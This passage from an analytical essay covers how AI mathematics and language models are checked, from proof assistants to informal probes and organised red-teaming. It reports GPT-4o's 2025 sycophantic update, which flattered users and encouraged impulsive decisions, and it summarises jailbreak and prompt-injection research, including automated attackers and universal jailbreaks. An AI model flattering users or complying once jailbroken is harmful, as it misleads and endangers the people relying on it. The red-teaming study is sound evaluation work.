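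*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that editors have always asked referees five questions at once, and that a proof assistant can answer one of them fully and another in part. It can fully answer whether the proof is correct, which the paper considers the question that referees of long proofs are least able to answer with certainty.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone omits "positive" when writing it in Lean, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof of that statement, but this would not disprove the theorem. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long. But it may rest on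 many definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning.

Lean can't be used to check whether a result is new or important, either. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions. A proof assistant would have accepted all of them, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

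This division of labour is valuable because AI produces mathematics so quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, refereeing them all would take about 570 days of specialists' time. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, which would cut the time needed to check validity to about 330 days. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

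Mathematicians had publicly agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which many regard as the central problem of number theory, before the proof arrived in November 2026. People then used software to confirm that the proof reached exactly that statement. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was valid and that it proved what everyone meant, but they couldn't yet follow why the hypothesis was true. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that no complete human-readable proof existed at that point. The first guides for readers reduced the central inequality to a list of assumptions that the guides didn't prove.

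### A conference asks for explanations

Conferences now have to deal with results that even their authors may not understand. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why the problem matters. Such authors can't answer questions after a talk, and their papers need the same reviewers as everyone else's.

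The committee adopted new rules for the 2027 meeting as an experiment. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, to make authors accountable for them. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it, but reviewers remain responsible for their verdicts. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that reviewers shouldn't have to reconstruct the main ideas from unclear writing, and that the committee may reject a badly written paper without a full review.

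The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the slides, but a listed author has to appear and do the talking. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so a true and important theorem could be rejected because its author can't explain it. This makes more sense for a meeting where people come to learn from each other than for a committee that only certifies theorems, especially when a computer can do the certifying.

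These rules shift work from overloaded reviewers to authors. The previous two meetings attracted about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, even if each paper gets only one review. The limit of five may have kept the total from rising further, but it can't do much about a growing number of authors.

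Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven per committee member, much less than reading the papers would take. But viewers can't question a recording, and the committee says it is worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions. An author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote and deliver it well. Ten minutes of live questions would be a harder test and would take each member less than three hours in total, although the member would first have to know each paper well enough to ask good questions.

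## Informal probing by individual testers

First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each solution, but most people form an opinion of a language model in a minute or two, by typing in a question they can answer themselves and looking at the reply. For years, critics and enthusiasts have swapped such examples to argue about what language models understand, often relying on a single answer.

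### What one prompt can prove

A single answer can disprove the claim that a model always gets a certain kind of question right, or that it never does. But it doesn't show how often the model succeeds, which is usually what people want to know.

Testers often conclude from a single failure that a model lacks an ability, which is a mistake because chance alone can produce the failure. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time will fail for about three in ten testers who ask it once, and those testers are the most likely to post their results. Repeating the question reduces this uncertainty, but slowly. A model that passes ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of 74%, because a model with that rate would pass ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

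Settings can also cause a failure. At a "temperature" of zero, a model always picks the most probable next word. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 40% and the right answer 60%, split into 30% for each of two wordings that start differently. With ordinary randomness the model is right in most attempts, but at zero it is wrong every time. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* reported that this had happened with some widely shared failures.

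The wording of the prompt matters too. In *GPT 3*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recorded many of the model's outputs and gave advice on how to prompt it. Gwern concluded that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, since a better prompt might have brought the knowledge out.

The rule is correct, but it favors the model. Someone who rewords a question until the model answers correctly must already know the answer, and a user who wants advice usually doesn't. Successes also need checking, because a model can get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and a famous question and its answer may have been in the training data.

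### Marcus and Davis against the GPT models

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of easy prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Asked to continue a text in which one trophy is added to two on a table, the model put the total at five. When GPT-3 came out, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis repeated the exercise in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). One prompt described a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

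In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He also tried a similar question for each prompt to check whether OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had. The following year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported the results for GPT-4.

| Prompts | Newer GPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
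|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right | 9 right |
| 6 that the first GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 right | 6 right |

Alexander thought some of the remaining failures were caused by the prompts. Asked to continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". This is a good guess at how a real text would continue, because few people from New Jersey would bother to say that they speak English. When Alexander instead had the model complete a sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered English.

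In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he cared about the general weakness, a poor grasp of physical and social events, rather than whether particular wordings still triggered it, and he saw no reason to think the weakness had gone. When the instruction "Let's think step by step" became popular as a way to improve GPT-3's reasoning, Davis found a question that the model still got wrong on his first attempt. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and the model's reasoning led to the answer of nine months.

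Marcus also explained that OpenAI had never given him and Davis access to GPT-3, so they had run about 150 prompts using someone else's access and published them all. Davis objected that Alexander had rerun only the failures and so couldn't detect any questions on which the newer model did worse. When Davis ran the full set on the newer model, he found a smaller improvement than Alexander had, and the model did worse on some questions.

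Rerunning only the questions a model failed makes even an unchanged model look better. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, it will fail about 50, and about 25 of those will come out right on a second try. But this can't explain GPT-4's results, because a model with a 50% chance on each question would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Training on the published examples is harder to rule out. In March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* reported that GPT-3, which had earlier given various absurd answers to a question about a meaningless correlation, now gave the same sensible answer every time. Some readers of the GPT-4 results suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's prompts. One reader replied that Marcus's and Alexander's posts contained GPT-3's bad continuations, so reading them wouldn't obviously help. Another had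 reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. New variants are the right test, since a model that has only memorised the published answers should fail them, but two examples are very few.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. They disagreed about how much those failures mattered. The bet would have shown little, because a determined tester can find some failures in almost any model in a day. The number of prompts needed to find each failure would have been more informative. Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that making it fail might take three paragraphs instead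 of one.

Alexander made a three-year bet with a reader called Vitor about image generators. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, often muddled complicated descriptions. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most such mistakes, while Vitor thought this would require a real internal model of the world. *Gary Marcus*, an index of posts on Alexander's blog, lists one that announced victory after three months and a later one called "Now I Really Won That AI Bet", so the first evidently hadn't settled the bet. Alexander's success supports his prediction that particular flaws disappear, but Marcus's claim was about whether new ones can still be found.

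Old failures can also make models look less capable than they are. In February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* accused Marcus of listing failures that models had already overcome.

### Questions with no sensible answer

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave ordinary-sounding answers to nonsense questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a month and a year.

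Defenders of GPT-3 replied that nobody had told it that it could reject a question. When they instructed it to answer "Yo be real" to questions that made no sense, it did so for many of them. Davis then tested a version of this prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

A list of only nonsense questions can't reveal this problem, because a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. A fair test has to include sensible questions that look similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model than GPT-3, still showed the original weakness when it listed changes to a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist.

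### The car wash question

In the best-known probe of 2026, testers ask a model whether someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash should walk or drive there to wash their car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post by a user called Kevin. He had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk.

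In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers. On a single run, 11 models gave the correct answer, which was to drive. He then asked each model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

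Wunderlich says the results "got worse" with repetition, but this is only because he applied a stricter standard. From the ten-run success rates, you would expect 10.6 models to pass a single run, almost exactly the number that did. Running each model once gave a good estimate of how common the failure was, but was unreliable for judging individual models. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, passed the single run and then failed all ten later runs.

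Sonar gave the correct answer for a bad reason. The stated reason was that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason for recommending walking.

Some people fail this test too. Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have tapped a button without thinking, but the result still shows that one wrong answer is weak evidence that a person or model can't reason.

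The prompt around the question strongly affects the answer. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it told the user to walk every time. When Jo told it to act as an expert adviser and to write down the situation, task, action and result in turn, it was right 17 of 20 times. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge, because even without the framework it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked.

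The remedy doesn't always work, however. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the same framework alone. When the framework was part of a longer set of instructions, of the kind a company might give a chatbot, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one set and six of 20 with another.

### How fast models came to pass it

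Some models could answer the car wash question when it went viral, and others still couldn't months later. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because models have learned it. Her colleague Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering) switched off.

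*The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks's retest on 3 May 2026, supports Hay more than Danilevsky. Horrocks asked a slightly different version of the question through the ordinary chat products and counted 21 failures in 51 runs. Every GPT model he tried failed with thinking off, and four gave the same wrong answer word for word. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Three Claude models passed on a setting that lets the model adjust how much it thinks. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 still answered that the user should walk and 12 answered that the user should drive.

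Horrocks also reports that DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which he attributes to an update, and that Mistral's new default model did worse than the old one. But he ran each configuration only once per round. Even without an update, a model that passes half the time would fail one round and pass the next in a quarter of cases.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could pass the viral question without understanding it, simply by favouring driving. Testers can check for this by changing the errand. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can leave the car at home, so a model that still recommends driving got the original question right for the wrong reason.

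Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a change of a few words removes the hidden requirement and reverses the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it also answered as if the requirement applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't, compared with about 10% for human raters. Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the questions with a requirement but fourth on the pairs.

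Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, got far worse results with 1,145 impossible requests that closely resemble Hofstadter's questions. One involves using a lighter 50 metres under water, and another paying with a photograph of banknotes. The prompts include many numbers that invite a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and refused to go along with it in 54.8% of cases.

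Four models took both tests, and their scores are hard to recognise as belonging to the same systems:

| Model | Li and colleagues, requirement applies | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 41.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the format. Li and colleagues offered two options, while Wu and colleagues' models had to object unprompted. The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. Li and colleagues fixed their questions before testing any model, but Wu and colleagues kept rewriting theirs until a strong model failed. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. An individual who tries 30 prompts and posts the funniest failure is also selecting for failures, but less systematically.

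Wu and colleagues' results also partly support each side of the older argument. Models that had gone along with an impossible request could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task, as Gwern's rule would lead you to expect. But in 44% of all cases GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the problem and carried on anyway, and knowledge the model didn't apply doesn't help a user who follows its plan.

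### Vibe checks and the GPT-4o update

Many testers form a general impression of a model by using it. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke is unsure how far to trust these "vibe checks", because he thinks people may be able to sense a model's ability but could also easily fool themselves. Others reuse a favourite test question, which becomes less useful as models improve. Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Early on, anyone could see which drawing was better, but if one model gets the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which is better.

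In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its measurements of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to OpenAI, automatic evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

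Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

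The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company believes that the changes in the release had together weakened the main training reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

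In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds the decision easy to understand. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all of them pointed the same way. Researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, and overruling those scores on a gut feeling seems risky. He adds that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one.

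The case shows that hands-on testing can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the metrics. The user trial worked properly, but it measured whether people liked the update, and they did, just as some raters prefer answers that agree with them. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same result with more confidence. The testers noticed something because they weren't limited to questions prepared in advance, though they didn't identify what it was.

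The GPT-4o case alone can't show how often testers' hunches are right. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 16 of the 95 sound ones. Four out of five hunches would then be false alarms. The GPT-4o case is as consistent with these numbers as it is with testers being right almost every time. People outside OpenAI learned of this hunch only because the launch went badly, and a company has little reason to publicize a tester's doubts about a launch that went well.

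First impressions also seem to have been wrong in some cases. Goedecke recalls that the mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out in 2025, yet three months later he considered it very strong at long programming tasks. In August 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested Claude Opus 4.8 because some users felt it was better than its successor, Opus 5. The older model completed 50 of 63 runs and the newer one completed 58. With so few runs, that difference is only just distinguishable from chance. The project also accepted that people might prefer the older model for reasons that a pass rate doesn't measure.

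After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to offer an early trial to users willing to give direct feedback. Testers' hunches would be easier to weigh if companies recorded them before every launch, including the successful ones, and later counted how many had been right.

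### When a model passes the tester's own level

Goedecke also suggests why people might stop noticing progress altogether. He is not a strong chess player and would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of their strength, he would think chess programs had stopped improving around then, although today's have about double the rating. In the same way, he argues, a language model would seem to improve quickly until it matched the person using it, and then seem to stop improving. He presents this as how steady progress would feel, not as proof that progress is steady.

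Arena's voters rated Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 almost equally, although Fable 5 did much better on longer agentic tasks. The voters may have been unable to recognize the better answers, but easy prompts could explain the result just as well, since even an expert sees little difference between two good answers.

The analogy also assumes that nobody can measure the result. But a beginner who doesn't understand a single chess move can let two programs play each other and see which one wins. Many uses of language models can also be judged by people who couldn't do the work themselves. A customer can tell whether a website works without being able to build one, and the Remote Labor Index has shown rapid progress on whole freelance projects. Goedecke himself worked out that GPT-5 was good by giving it hard problems from his own job, though it took him months. His plateau should therefore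 appear mainly where judging the work takes about as much skill as doing it, as with legal strategy or a plan for an experiment.

Models also don't overtake a person at everything at once. Some of the models that fail the car wash question can write programs that most people who mock them for failing could not. Someone who tries only trick questions may therefore keep finding failures and see no progress. Similarly, if each new model's research plans are better than the last model's but still not good enough to use, a researcher who asks only whether a plan is usable will reject them all and conclude that nothing has changed.

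Chess would be a good way to test Goedecke's claim because the programs' strengths are known. Researchers could show players of different skill levels the moves that two programs chose in the same positions, hide the results, and ask which program is stronger. If he is right, weak players should do no better than chance once both programs are well above their level, while stronger players should still be able to tell.

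## Organised searches for failures

Individual testers usually publish only the prompts that made the model fail, so readers can't tell how hard they had to look. An organised search has many testers, a shared target and a record of every attempt. Researchers can use that record to work out how much effort each failure took to find and what the testers probably missed.

### How many tries a failure takes

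Suppose a share p of prompts makes a model fail, and a tester tries n prompts chosen independently at random. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester needs 29 tries if 10% of prompts fail, 299 if 1% fail, and 2,995 if 0.1% fail. If each prompt takes two minutes to write and check, 2,995 tries take about 100 hours.

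By the same formula, a tester who sees 300 passes in a row can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts chosen in the same way. The tries must also be independent, because a tester may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one idea than from the first.

Skilled testers need far fewer tries than a random search because they look where failure is likely. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice on 20% of questions about drug interactions and none on anything else, and 1% of ordinary prompts are about drug interactions. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, so a random search needs about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of finding a failure, while a pharmacist who suspects the weakness and asks only about drug interactions needs 14.

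The pharmacist's success rate of 20% is a hundred times the failure rate users experience. If only one prompt in 10,000 were about drug interactions, users would see a hundredth as many failures, but the pharmacist's rate would still be 20%. To estimate the users' rate from the tester's, you need to know how often ordinary prompts fall in the area the tester searched, and few red-teaming campaigns measure that.

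### Writing, testing and retraining

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, made the search part of a model's training. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round went as follows:

1. A crowdworker saw a passage and one of the three verdicts, and wrote a statement that deserved that verdict but might fool the model.
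2. The model's answer appeared at once. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model disagreed with the writer, two other people judged the statement, and a third broke ties.
4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test, trained a stronger model on the rest of the data and began again.

In one case, the passage contrasted melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The model accepted a statement that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The writer and two checkers called the statement definitely incorrect, while a third checker thought the passage didn't show whether it was true.

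| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Checkers confirmed the model's error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The first two rounds used only Wikipedia. The third added news, fiction, speech and other text, which explains why the overall error rate stopped falling. Retraining doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also replaced BERT, the first round's model, with the stronger RoBERTa.

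The first two rows also show that checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round but only 49% in the second. As the model improved, a larger share of its disagreements with writers came from doubtful statements or the writers' own mistakes. Without the checking, the campaign would have overstated the model's error rate by a factor of 1.6 in the first round and 2 in the second.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this loop into a public platform with four tasks. Over all rounds to that point, confirmed errors made up 33% of examples for inference, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% for detecting hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates, since the tasks used different models and interfaces. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using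 crowdworkers. The hate speech model's error rate fell over four rounds, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of tests.

An example for *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier datasets whose writers did not have to fool a model. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool.

### One model's quirks

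Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using such failures as a benchmark. Suppose models A and B each fail 10 of 100 questions, with no overlap. If testers collect the questions that A fails, A scores 0% on the resulting test and B scores 100%, although they are equally good. A developer could top the ranking with a model that merely makes different mistakes. Like Alexander's rerun of GPT-3's failures, the test also can't reveal skills that a later model has lost.

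The results from *Adversarial NLI* partly support this. BERT scored zero on the first round's test because the test consisted of its own errors. RoBERTa, with the same standard training, got 48% right, compared with 33% for guessing. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat a third model, XLNet, by 6 points on the test built from BERT's errors but trailed it by 2 and 4 points on the tests built from RoBERTa's errors. The ranking seems to have depended on which model the writers had been trying to fool.

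However, different models shared many of the weaknesses. BERT scored only 29% on the second round's test, worse than guessing, even though the writers had been trying to fool RoBERTa. This is only limited evidence that weaknesses carry over between models, because RoBERTa is closely related to BERT.

Kiela and colleagues accepted the risk and proposed reducing it by having testers face several different models at once, keeping the tests from earlier rounds, and adding ordinary examples. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees a fair test of models that don't exist yet. They also argued that a system's worst case matters more than its average if people will rely on it in critical settings. That is a good reason to search for failures, but it doesn't make the resulting collection a fair way to rank models.

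Bowman and Dahl preferred large, carefully checked tests of ordinary examples, though these become expensive as models improve. Raising accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as raising it from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting the smaller increase takes a hundred times as many questions. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl also saw a use for adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems. Safety testers have since begun to measure something similar.

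### Anthropic's 2022 campaign

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large searches for harmful behaviour in chatbots. The team at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something offensive or harmful. Testers didn't know which model they had. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

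The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and in four types:

- a plain language model that had seen one example of a conversation;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a preference model chose the least harmful;
- a model trained by RLHF to produce replies that the preference model scored as harmless.

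The paper's main finding is that larger RLHF models were harder to break, while size made little difference for the other three types. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to break overall, but often because they gave evasive answers.

The finding about size rests on a weak measure, the preference model's scores, because the RLHF models had been trained to score well with that kind of preference model. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Larger RLHF models may have been safer, or they may only have been better at scoring well with the preference model.

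Human ratings weren't a reliable standard either. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated how successful each attempt had been. Fleiss's kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters, was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original tester together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. Some disagreement was probably unavoidable, because the researchers had deliberately not defined "harmful". Some testers also asked for dangerous technical instructions, and a reviewer without the relevant training can't tell whether they would work.

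Nearly 39,000 attempts still left large gaps in coverage. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts. They earned more by finishing faster, and some of them filled in the same template again and again. Nobody tried to get harmful code from the models, although the models had learned some programming. In informal tests, the researchers found a class of successful attacks that was absent from the crowdworkers' data. The testers drew on a limited stock of ideas, so their attempts weren't independent and the 3/p rule didn't apply. Under that rule, 39,000 independent tries would almost certainly reveal any failure that occurs once in 10,000.

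### Letting a model write the prompts

Hand-written prompts are expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a model write them. Their system generated half a million questions of the kind people ask to start a conversation, put them to a chatbot from DeepMind, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. If it had flagged none, the upper limit on the failure rate for questions like those would have been about six in a million by the 3/p rule.

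The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and its success rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot had not changed. The new questions repeatedly targeted one weak spot, and 78% of them contained the same word. Neither 3.7% nor 40% is the rate users would have seen, because neither set of questions was a sample of what users ask.

Perez and colleagues also found that 36% of the human-written questions they used for comparison were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first half million questions from the automatic search. Testers who start with offensive questions may miss harmless-looking ones that also lead to bad replies.

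The reliability of an automatic search depends on the classifier that judges its results. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, half a million questions will produce about 4,800 false alarms. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), human participants without special training elicited no replies that the classifier rated as probably toxic, while the automatic search elicited many. But some of these were evidently the classifier's mistakes. One of the listed successes is a polite reply explaining that cats can't be friends with people, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic.

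Another comparison from the same year favoured people. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. However, the people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks were limited to one message, so the difference may be due as much to the extra messages as to human skill.

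By 2026, automatic search had become much stronger. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while they learned to resist it. It specialises in prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions that its user or operator didn't authorise. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The number of attempts could account for much of a gap like this. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, a searcher who makes 14 attempts per scenario will succeed in 13% of scenarios, and one who makes 183 will succeed in 84%. This matters to anyone who concludes that the machine's attempts are individually better, but hardly matters to a company that wants to find failures, since the point of automating is to make attempts easy to produce.

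OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against these attacks, much as Nie and colleagues retrained their models between rounds. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's own direct injections. The Decoder reports a rate of about 3.8% on a set of stronger injections. An attacker would need about 6,000 independent tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success at the first rate, and 78 at the second. As with the earlier benchmarks, a model's results against the opponent it trained with can be a poor guide to its results against others.

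OpenAI still uses both kinds of search. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for general ways around the safeguards, and also employed expert and outside testers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reran attacks that had worked in earlier testing and added new rounds of automated testing.

### Expert hours per failure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a system to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. The first expert only had to find and apply a weakness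 that was already public, while the second had to develop a new method.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found progress to be very uneven. Basic, widely available methods still got past the safeguards of some recent systems. The same system could be well defended against biological misuse and poorly defended in other areas. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards.

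In a public competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the strength of a system's safeguards mostly to how much effort its developer put into them. Jailbreaks differ in this way from trick questions like the one about the car wash, which models tend to get right as they improve.

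Testers kept finding failures. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. That time isn't directly comparable with the seven-hour figure, which was for biology.

The extra hours reduce how much testers can cover. In a 40-hour week, an expert could complete 240 ten-minute searches but only five that take seven hours each. A developer may also change its safeguards after every discovery, and each new version needs another search. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's test, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

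The number of expert hours needed to jailbreak a system may soon be the wrong measure of how well it is defended. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool pays for computing time instead of expertise, so the attack's cost in money is more informative.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports costs of this kind. Its testers tried, under identical conditions, to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. They didn't succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows only that the methods and money they used weren't enough. This is close to the competition that Bowman and Dahl had suggested, since it compares models by how hard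 it is to find their failures instead of by their scores on one model's old mistakes.

### What people still find

According to gmagazine, OpenAI concedes that human testers are still needed to find attacks that span several messages or involve images. Searching whole conversations is harder to automate because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every message.

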